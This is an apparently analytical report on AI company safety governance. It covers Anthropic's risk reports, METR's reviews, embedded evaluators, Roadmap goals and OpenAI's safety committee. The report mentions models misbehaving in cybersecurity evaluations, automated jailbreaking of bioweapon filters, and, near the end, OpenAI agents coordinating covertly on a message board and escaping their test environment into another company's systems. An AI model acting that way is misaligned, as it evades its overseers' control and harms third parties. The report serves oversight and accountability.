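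The filter gap reflects poorly on both of Anthropic's policies. Before February 2026, ASL-3 allowed lighter safeguards for internal use and sufficiently trusted users, but required access controls and monitoring instead. Anthropic seems unlikely to have met that standard, since contractors were poorly vetted and there were no records of flagged requests. The pause commitment was in force for about nine of the eleven months, but it didn't help because Anthropic believed the missing safeguard was working and so had no reason to stop the deployment.

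The February Risk Report also missed the gap. Anthropic admitted in August that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. This is one of the better arguments for regular reports, because a company that has to review its last assessment may find mistakes in it and has to explain them in public.

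But the schedule also let Anthropic wait until mid-August to tell the public, although it had turned the filters on by April. The four-month delay broke no rule, because Anthropic had to publish updates between reports only for new models, not for failures of old safeguards.

### The misalignment rating and the redacted incident

Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, citing recent incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it was uncertain. It also revealed that it was using an unreleased model, called Model 2 in the report, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not gone through all the tests that precede a public release.

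Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and had it review a draft of the misalignment section. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model wrote that the section was largely faithful but that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment when the company could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, some would have been worth addressing in more detail.

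Anthropic was candid in publishing this, but a Claude model's review of a report on Claude models can't replace an outsider's. The review itself began with a note about this conflict of interest. The useful part is its specific objection about the incident, because it gives an outside reviewer something to ask for.

### What METR could see and publish

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments before Risk Reports existed. The table shows the interval between each document and METR's review of it.

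| Document | Part reviewed | Document published | Review published | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole report | 10 February | 12 March | 30 days |
| February Risk Report | Automated research | By 24 February | 8 May | At least 73 days |
| August Risk Report | Misalignment | 14 August | 20 October | 67 days |
| August Risk Report | Automated research | 14 August | 5 November | 83 days |

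METR (2026) received an unredacted version of the sabotage report, and Anthropic had prepared a revised text by 3 March. METR later wrote that Anthropic showed it five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. Reviewers can evidently get useful access and reach a conclusion within a month.

The May review, METR (2026), was the most critical of the four. It found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people at the company used its models. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, the report overlooked the possibility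 that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons Anthropic had not given. By May, METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field. METR wrote that with only the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It expected Anthropic to revise the public text in response.

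The October review covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). In that section, Anthropic based its case on eight claims, including that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation it listed was that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

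This review also had the most limited access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. Even an unused veto is a problem, because readers can't know about reviews that a company has blocked. The veto broke no promise because this review was voluntary, but in a compulsory review it would have violated the freedom to publish that Anthropic promised reviewers.

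METR had much better access for the November review, including extensive internal data. It concluded that the risk was low and that the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. These conclusions are consistent, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger does. But they leave the public relying on a judgement that the danger is still some way off.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the November review, reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for that judgement. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk and tell readers when they depended on redacted material. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible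 interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain how to combine it.

Anthropic has a good reason for redacting, since publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the risk from it. As a result, readers have to trust METR on the most important question, where they previously had to trust Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has shown that it will publish criticism of the company, but readers still cannot check the argument for themselves.

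Neither review of the August report covered the section on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic disclosed the filter gap. According to The Next Web, the LTBT had not asked for an outside review by the time the report came out. METR specialises in the autonomous abilities of AI, so another reviewer may be better suited to the biological section. METR has given a public opinion on the two risks it reviewed, but not on whether Anthropic looked hard enough for misuse by its contractors.

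### Can a review that follows deployment affect it?

METR published its last review of the August report 113 days after the date the report applied to. The review came too late to influence Anthropic's decisions to release the models that were public by then or to start using Model 2 internally. If Anthropic had followed the timetable for a compulsory review, METR's comments would have been due around mid-September, which was also after Anthropic had made its decisions about the models in the report.

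This delay results partly from how Anthropic designed the reports, which cover a period rather than a particular release. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before the board and the LTBT receive it. Anthropic said it would try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the LTBT looked at a report, and that it might require this later. Version 3.4 has the same aim.

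A late review can still do some good. Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls or rents, so it can restrict a model later found to be dangerous, which it couldn't do if it had published the weights. A review can also improve the next report, as METR's criticisms of the survey probably did. A late reviewer also has evidence that doesn't exist before release. METR accepted the February conclusion partly because nothing had happened in the meantime, which a reviewer working before the launch of Opus 4.6 could not have known.

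However, this last advantage exists only if the model turns out to be safe. If Opus 4.6 had been capable of automating research, METR would have been reviewing an argument that its own evidence didn't adequately support, months after people had started using the model. Reviewing a model after its release works much better for finding weak reasoning than for stopping a dangerous deployment.

An alarming review also does not oblige Anthropic to act. METR's finding about the early warning threshold did not make the July models "highly capable" under the policy, because only Anthropic's own conclusion can do that. If Anthropic had kept its old rule of treating a model as over a threshold unless it could rule that out, it would have found it difficult to set aside a finding like METR's.

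Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even testing a model shortly before release is too late for some of the worst risks. A misaligned model could do damage inside a company long before the public can use it, and the danger depends on the company's procedures as well as the model. Apollo tests AI models and wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in this conclusion. But the argument is sound, and Anthropic's reports describe the kind of internal use that worries Apollo.

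### Evaluators with employee-like access

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how the company trained its models and the finished models. Amodei called on every leading developer to do the same and wrote that Anthropic was committing to it unilaterally and immediately.

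Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announces that a METR team has started to receive this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face and several others. It had also promised the government part of what it announced, by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external evaluators or auditors.

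Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's team has six members. They have company laptops, desks in the office and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

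These terms are much better than those of the October review. They also look better than those of the November assessment, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR's November publications therefore do not show what it can publish under the new rules, even though its team had started work by then. The new rules will first be properly tested when a finding embarrasses Anthropic and falls outside the agreed categories.

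EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes a further reservation from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Examining training, incidents and compliance at a company this size would also be a lot of work for six people.

Gyges (2026) goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for the job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

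Social ties are a real weakness, but METR's record counts against the idea that it simply approves what Anthropic writes. It called the evidence in the February report inadequate and told readers how much of the evidence behind its November assessment they weren't allowed to see. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Anthropic can dismiss METR, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic wouldn't have to amend its RSP to do so, because it hasn't written the embedded evaluators into it.

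## Has Anthropic met the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap?

Anthropic set eight Roadmap goals in February 2026 and, by its own account, had met four of them by early December. It had retired a fifth, which it had only partly met, and was still working on the other three. Outsiders can confirm only one of the four completed goals from public evidence.

The Roadmap covers security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Version 3.0 of the RSP requires Anthropic to maintain it, report whether it achieves each goal and set new goals when it does. Anthropic can therefore miss a goal without breaking the policy, but it must report the miss. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained that Anthropic separates these goals from its commitments when the commitments aren't really commitments either. GovAI was more open-minded, and thought the balance of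 good and harm from the February rewrite would depend partly on how Anthropic implemented it.

### The "forcing function" and the rule on lowering goals

A forcing function makes people do work they would otherwise put off. Anthropic wants the Roadmap to have this effect because many of the goals need several departments to cooperate, and sometimes to put this work ahead of more immediate commercial priorities. A public deadline gives the people responsible a better case when they ask for staff and computing power. On the current version of the page, Anthropic (2026) says the RSP acted as a forcing function for its ASL-3 protections.

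A forcing function only works if the company can't easily relax the goal. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. It can still lower a goal because its priorities have changed or because it no longer thinks the work is useful, and it has done both. Dropping a safeguard that turns out to be pointless is reasonable in principle, but outsiders will struggle to tell a goal that Anthropic couldn't meet from one that would have cost more than it wanted to spend.

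The goals matter more than their soft wording suggests. Anthropic's policy lists several of them as planned protections for AI that can automate the work of top research teams. The company thought such AI was plausible as soon as early 2027. The goals are probably the closest thing it now has to the ASL-4 safeguards it never described.

### Every goal from February 2026

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of each closed goal, so readers can compare the results with what the company first promised. The table includes two research goals that Anthropic added in April to replace its goal of launching that research.

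| Goal | Original target | Later changes | Latest position | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Replaced by the next two goals | Declared complete on 2 April | Anthropic's statement |
| Simulate extreme security, phase 1 (set in April) | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | Declared broadly achieved; physical controls largely left out | Anthropic's statement |
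| Prototype for tracing outputs to a model's weights (set in April) | 30 September 2026 | Dropped the word "provable" | Declared achieved | Anthropic's statement |
| Internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished on 29 March; no new dated goal followed | Anthropic's statement |
| Roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None | Published by 10 June; declared complete on 8 July | The document itself |
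| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Deadline for publishing updates reworded in July | Retired on 19 October, partly met | System cards and Risk Reports, for some parts |
| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed on 6 October 2026 | Summary figures |
| Automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | None | Still running | None yet |
| "Eyes on everything" monitoring | 1 January 2027 | None | Still running | None yet |
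| Security improvements across the company | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added in October | Still running | None yet |

A June copy of the page (Anthropic, 2026) supports the archive. It lists the same goals, wording and dates, except that the heading gives 15 September for phase 1 of the security simulation. The log on the same page already gave 30 September, so the company's later explanation that 15 September was a typo is credible.

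Anthropic publicised its successes more widely than its changes of plan. On 2 April, it announced on its main policy page that it had achieved two of its goals. On 5 May, it postponed one security project and decided against a new data-retention goal, but the policy page has no entry for that date, so readers had to look at the Roadmap itself to learn of these changes.

### The security projects

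Anthropic chose two projects for its moonshot research. One was a very small-scale simulation of how the company would work under extreme security, including isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical controls. Phase 1 required only an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

Anthropic postponed phase 1 by four and a half months, ten days before it was due. It wanted the people assigned to it to work on its broader security goal instead, which it thought would do more for safety. It also said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. The change of priorities fits the rule on lowering goals, though outsiders cannot check whether the broader work sped up as a result.

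By October, the project had in some ways gone further than phase 1 required. Anthropic had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had also compiled an inventory and started putting the controls into production. But it had not focused on the physical controls, which it had listed as part of the simulation. An isolated network is much less useful if an intruder can reach the machines. Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its broader goal on the same day, so it may still do some of that work, but the target date for that goal is nine months later.

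The other project was a way to sign a model's outputs so that staff could confirm which weights had produced them. If attackers secretly altered or replaced a model, the signatures should reveal it. Anthropic built a prototype and began signing all the text its models produce internally, which is more than the goal required. The system has detected one harmless glitch. Anthropic stopped calling the technique "provable inference" because it now thinks it can get enough assurance in other ways. Anthropic may well be right, but a high degree of assurance is a lower standard than the proof it had promised to prototype.

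### A report and a policy proposal

Anthropic does not keep the data of customers who have a "zero data retention" arrangement. This protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. In February, Anthropic said it would analyse the problem and "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals based on it". But the details under the same heading allowed it to announce within six weeks that it would set no new goal.

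Anthropic finished the analysis three days early and announced on 5 May that it would not set a goal, because it had started a major project on data retention for certain future models and thought that "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions". Anthropic may be right about this project, but by the same reasoning it would not have to publish a date for anything it already intends to do. It kept its promise as the details defined it, but outsiders have no deadline to check.

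Anthropic declared its policy goal complete on 8 July, a week after the deadline, but it had published the document it was relying on, the Advanced AI Framework, by 10 June, when Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on it. In the framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage outside evaluators and disclose incidents. It also proposes investments to make society more resilient to biological and cyber attacks. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* adds that companies could face fines tied to their global revenue.

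These proposals may have been less ambitious than the goal. Anthropic had promised ways to manage AI risks globally, with a "regulatory ladder" that might eventually resemble the regulation of nuclear energy. The framework covers what governments should do in the near term. The company has promoted it to federal and state lawmakers in the United States, and its draft bill based on the framework is fairly cautious. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Proving that a risk is imminent could be very difficult with a model whose abilities nobody fully understands.

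Anthropic still developed and shared proposals, as it had promised, but it was slower to follow them up. It said in July that it planned to set another policy goal and didn't do so until 19 October, which left the Roadmap without an open policy goal for 103 days.

### Automated red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic already paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks through a bug bounty programme, but it worried that the programme would not prepare it for attacks by a state with a large team. It set out to build an internal red-teaming method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants combined. The method had to work against the filters for chemical and biological weapons.

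This was one of the better goals because Anthropic chose the test in advance. It would write a report comparing its internal findings with the bounty findings, and the goal would be met if its own were more substantial in aggregate. Anthropic was only moderately confident that it would succeed by 1 January 2027, so the goal probably didn't just describe work it had nearly finished.

Anthropic built an automated system and compared its results with the best human submissions to bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison paired each of eight bounty questions with each of three generations of Anthropic's biological weapons filters, for a total of 24 pairings. The automated system did better than the best human submission in 23 pairings and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

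Luck is a very unlikely explanation. If the system and the best human had been evenly matched, the chance of at least 23 wins in 24 independent contests would be about 1 in 670,000. The contests weren't independent, because each of the eight questions appeared three times, but even eight wins out of eight would have only a 1 in 256 chance.

The more serious doubts are about what Anthropic measured. The published results cover biological filters, while the goal also mentioned chemical weapons. Anthropic compared the system with the best human submission, which is a sensible way to measure the strongest attack on each question, but the participants as a group might have found a wider variety of attacks than the system did. Anthropic has not explained how it scored the attempts or chose the eight questions. It plans a longer post, which could resolve many of these doubts.

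The goal also tested only how well Anthropic could attack its filters. A system that finds better jailbreaks in two days makes the public safer if the company then fixes the weaknesses it finds, but the February goal set no target for fixing them. This is still the most convincing of the results that outsiders can't verify, because Anthropic set a difficult test, published the score and finished almost three months early.

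### Upholding Claude's Constitution

Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public account of how it wants its models to behave. The goal was to check more systematically that training and behaviour matched it. Unlike the red-teaming goal, it bundled together several promises, and Anthropic kept some of them better than others:

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution in line with the one used in training | Anthropic says it did, after rewording the deadline |
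| Regularly check a representative sample of training data and rewards | Began, then stopped doing it routinely |
| Use interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) in alignment assessments | Evidence appears in all recent system cards |
| Thoroughly test its own arguments that its models are aligned | Done, but less extensively than intended |
| Assess public models before release, and riskier internal ones within a reasonable time | Not clear from the closing statement |

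Anthropic originally promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July it described a new wording of this promise as a clarification. Under the new wording, the 90 days begin when the company deploys a model trained on the changed text. The public may have to wait longer for updates, but this is a small loss because a draft matters much less to the public if Anthropic hasn't used it to train a deployed model.

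Dropping the routine check of training data is more significant. Anthropic said the check had found nothing that its existing reviews missed. When it repeated the check on another sample, it again found nothing. If the existing reviews are good, this is a respectable reason to spend the effort elsewhere.

But a check can find nothing because it isn't sensitive enough. The plan was to look for egregious inconsistencies that Claude could detect, so a blind spot in Claude might affect both the training and the check. Anthropic doesn't report planting bad examples to test whether the process caught them, or say how large the sample was. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapons filters shows that repeated checks are useful even when everyone expects them to find nothing.

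Anthropic's shortfall in testing its alignment arguments is harder to excuse. The company deliberately trained misaligned models to see whether its assessments would expose them, and it published the findings. It then acknowledged that it had done less of this testing than intended and gave no reason. This could be the sort of retreat that its rule on lowering goals was supposed to prevent, though the company deserves some credit for reporting the shortfall.

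Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after it was due and said it would think more about which alignment goals were most effective. It kept only the promise to update the public Constitution. The Roadmap's alignment section now has no dated goal, although the monitoring goal covers some of the same concerns. Anthropic still expects to be carrying out consistent, systematic alignment audits by the time its models can automate research, but it no longer gives a date by which outsiders could check this.

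### The goals still running

Two of the remaining February goals are due on 1 January 2027. One is a system that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of Anthropic's products. This requires looking for patterns across many users, because a careful attacker can spread an operation over many requests that each look harmless.

The other goal is to move towards an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic keeps central records of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for dangerous behaviour by people or models. In the RSP, Anthropic planned to "achieve" this state, but the Roadmap's heading is worded only as "moving toward" it, so Anthropic could claim success with incomplete coverage.

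The broad security goal isn't due until 1 July 2027, and requires Anthropic to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements. In October, Anthropic made the goal more ambitious by adding data centres and the security of its computing platforms to the list. But the deadline may be too late, because if AI can automate the work of top research teams in early 2027, Anthropic will have models that are very valuable to foreign states several months before it expects to meet the goal.

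Anthropic has at least slowed down once for related reasons. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the company postponed training its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No Roadmap goal required the delay, and none requires the company to wait longer if it misses its January targets.

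### How many goals has Anthropic met?

The answer depends mainly on how much one trusts Anthropic. The two counts below leave out the three goals still running.

| Reading | February goals met | Including the two research goals from April |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: accept Anthropic's account and verdict | 4 of 5 | 6 of 7 |
| Strict: require public evidence that Anthropic did the promised work by the original date | 1 of 5 | 1 of 7 |

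On the lenient reading, only the Constitution goal fails, and Anthropic doesn't claim to have completed it. The policy roadmap is the only goal that passes on the strict reading, because anyone can read the document and confirm when it came out. Of the rest, the phase 1 security project missed its original date and the Constitution goal fell short. The launch of the security projects, the data-retention report, the output-signing prototype and the red-teaming result fail the strict reading only because they can't be verified.

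Anthropic's verdicts seem mostly fair on the facts it gives. An outside grader who accepted those facts would probably still pass four of the five February goals, with a deduction for the missing chemical weapons results, and would mark phase 1 of the security simulation as late and altered. But Anthropic also supplies nearly all the facts, which is a larger problem than how it grades itself.

Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because describing a company's defences in detail would help attackers. Anthropic shares the unredacted Roadmap with all full-time employees, its board and the LTBT, so many people could notice a false claim. The embedded evaluators could also confirm results without publishing the details. Neither arrangement has yet produced an independent public grade.

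The goal that Anthropic retired is easier to check than most of those it completed. Anyone can look in the system cards for the promised interpretability evidence, but Anthropic could meet the data-retention goal without anyone outside the company seeing the report.

### The policy goals due in December and January

In October, Anthropic set two more policy goals, and neither is due yet. One is to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support embedded evaluators, including who pays them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that the field had no standards for access or reporting and no settled system of funding.

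The company has already published or drafted some ideas that such a proposal could include. Its draft bill would let AI companies pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny. In the November essay that announced the 14-day wait, Amodei also proposed making embedded evaluators compulsory at all frontier companies. But he called his proposals "an early outline" of possible legislation, so it is too early to count the December goal as met. A new proposal that only repeated these ideas would add little.

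Anthropic has promised that by 15 January 2027 it will either publish a proposal on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to, so it can meet this goal without proposing anything. It now thinks governments may need to limit that pace directly, because automated research could advance faster than safety measures. In the November essay, Amodei suggested that legislation could require a similar wait of every frontier developer and could also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

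## Did oversight bodies offered as replacements gain real power?

Anthropic can publish a Risk Report or miss a dated goal and still release whatever model it likes. An oversight body might be able to stop it, so such a body could be the strongest kind of replacement. It is also easy to create one that changes nothing. How much power it has depends on:

- who chooses its members
- what it sees, and whether it sees it before the company decides
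- whether it can delay or stop a release, or only give advice
- whether it has ever done so
- whether the public learns what it did

An oversight body that has never blocked a release may be weak, or it may be so strong that staff don't submit models they expect it to reject. Outsiders can't tell which unless somebody reports on its work.

The most useful case to test is OpenAI, which closed its best-known safety team in May 2024. Later that month, it formed a committee that eventually gained power over releases.

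### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The promise was smaller than it sounds because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, not of what it would have later. Spread evenly, it came to 5% of the 2023 amount each year. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled every year, that yearly amount would have been less than 0.2% of its capacity in the fourth year.

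The OpenAI team doesn't seem to have received the computing power it was promised. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never got close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One of them said the company never explained whether it meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year.

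These sources were anonymous, and any research team would like more computing power than it gets. But Leike said publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. The sources mainly disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. That would reflect worse on OpenAI, which couldn't then blame the shortage on a boardroom fight nobody had foreseen when it made the promise.

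OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, about ten months after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike left. It didn't withdraw the computing promise. The company and Altman later said they were upholding it, interpreting it as covering safety work across the company. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, in which OpenAI introduced the team and dedicated the computing power to the team's work.

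"Altered" is the best label because OpenAI changed who would receive the computing power. Outsiders can't verify the amount without figures from the company. OpenAI still has until July 2027 to provide the full 20%, although the team it was meant for no longer exists.

### What did OpenAI offer in place of the team?

OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of the team that they would move to other parts of the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike's criticism by describing the approach they wanted, which, according to Kahn, put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. So OpenAI offered to replace the team by spreading the work across other teams and changing the kind of work they did.

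The Safety and Security Committee, which the board formed on 28 May, looks like a replacement mainly because of its timing. Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards* points out that it came weeks after OpenAI had effectively disbanded the Superalignment team, and Cyprus Mail (2024) mentions both events in one story. But OpenAI (2024) didn't mention the team when it announced the committee, so the link is an outsider's inference. The two also did different jobs, since a committee can review safety research but can't make up for research that nobody is doing.

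Some evidence suggests that the work continued elsewhere. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that about 200 people at the company worked on safety (Lopatto and Field, 2026). They included a team that trains models to follow human values and others that work on guardrails, evaluations and investigations. The group is eight times the size of the Superalignment team, but many of these people work on the safety of current models, while Superalignment was supposed to prepare for much stronger ones.

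When asked about the teams OpenAI had closed, Kolter said that other teams were doing some of their research. Some of the closed teams' researchers had left the company. Fortune (2024) named eight safety researchers, besides Sutskever and Leike, who had left by that August, including John Schulman, whom OpenAI had put on the new committee three months earlier. In 2026, OpenAI declined to comment when a reporter asked how it was approaching the alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most tasks, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Outsiders can therefore confirm that OpenAI employs many safety staff, but not that anyone took over the problem Superalignment was working on.

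### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI gave a similar answer when it closed two more teams. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI, and distributed the work among other teams. In February 2026 it closed the Mission Alignment team, reassigned its members and made its leader, Josh Achiam, "chief futurist".

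Achiam told the court that his new job as a futurist involves thinking about AI's side effects on society, the economy and security. The work may be useful, but a futurist has no obvious power to delay a release, and one person is a weak substitute for a team.

Reorganisations are normal at a company growing this quickly, and a safety specialist who works alongside product developers may have more influence than one in a separate group. But a named team has a leader who can complain publicly when it lacks resources, as Leike did. Once the work is spread across the company, outsiders have no budget or list of results to ask about. OpenAI made this kind of replacement three times in less than two years, and none could be verified.

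### From an advisory committee to an independent one

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began with very little independence. Sam Altman, the company's CEO, was one of the four directors who led it, and five OpenAI technical and policy experts also sat on it. The committee could only make recommendations to the board. Its first task was to spend 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes, after which OpenAI would publish an update on the recommendations it had adopted.

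The 90 days ended on 26 August 2024, and OpenAI published the results three weeks later. It hadn't set a date for publication, so it delivered what it promised. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that it was adopting recommendations in five areas. Some of the wording was vague, such as its plans to "explore more opportunities" for independent testing and "look for more ways" to explain its safety work.

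The change to the committee itself was much more definite. Altman and the employees left, and Kolter became chair, with three other directors as members. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee, "along with the full board", could delay a launch until those leaders dealt with its concerns.

This committee was stronger than the one OpenAI had announced in May. It still wasn't fully independent, because all four members were directors of the company they were overseeing. OpenAI also didn't explain what would happen if the committee wanted a delay and the rest of the board disagreed. By February 2025, OpenAI described the power to delay a release as the committee's own, without mentioning the full board (OpenAI, 2025).

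### What California and Delaware secured

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new corporate structure that would have weakened its nonprofit's oversight. As the campaign group Not For Private Gain points out, the nonprofit, which had controlled the company, would have become a separate philanthropic organisation with no explicit role in AI safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit, reviewed the plan and in October 2025 accepted a revised version that kept the nonprofit in control of the new for-profit company.

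Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair can't be a director of the for-profit company but can attend all of that company's board and committee meetings. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company and the nonprofit had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. In deciding such matters, committee members and company directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not what shareholders would earn.

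On paper, the committee's authority under OpenAI's agreement with California is a stronger check than the Preparedness Framework, which a model can pass by staying below a threshold or having sufficient safeguards. It is also harder to undo, because OpenAI can rewrite its framework alone but needs the state's consent to end the agreement, and a court in San Francisco would settle any dispute. One weakness is that the agreement doesn't expressly let California veto a material change to the committee's authority, though the nonprofit must notify the state before making one.

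In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter says the agreements largely confirmed the power the committee already had. Their main value was therefore to protect that power during a restructuring that could have removed it. State officials deserve much of the credit for that, since OpenAI's first plan had given the nonprofit no safety role.

### Two formal delays

In the same interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. One critic had just told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

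About six months later, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), citing the trial transcript, reports that he also said nobody had resisted. This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what it is shown.

Kolter's statements about the delays would be better evidence with more detail. In the published accounts, he didn't identify the models or explain how long the delays lasted and what OpenAI changed as a result. He also described the delays as requests, although the agreement with California lets the committee require them. A request has the same effect as an order if the company complies, but the committee's power would only really be tested if a delay was expensive and the company objected.

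The public learned this much only because Musk sued. OpenAI doesn't have to report how the committee uses its powers. The for-profit company must publish a report on progress toward its mission at least once a year, but California's terms don't require the report to mention the committee. Not For Private Gain asked the company to cover the committee's work in the first report, which was due by late October 2026 and had not appeared by early September.

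The public explanation for OpenAI's later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't support crediting the committee, which may have been involved but isn't mentioned. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company delayed the model in September because of concerns its researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before, in a second pause separate from the one in August.

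### Did the committee know about the escaped agents?

The committee's power to halt a release was of little use in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into another company's systems before any model release was at issue. To step in during testing, the committee would have had to learn about the problem then, which raises the question of what it sees at that stage.

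The committee had several weeks to act. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate were using an improvised message board from 12 May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed a server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations three days later. The break-in at Hugging Face followed. Not For Private Gain, which reconstructed this sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports, couldn't establish whether anyone told the committee before the break-in.

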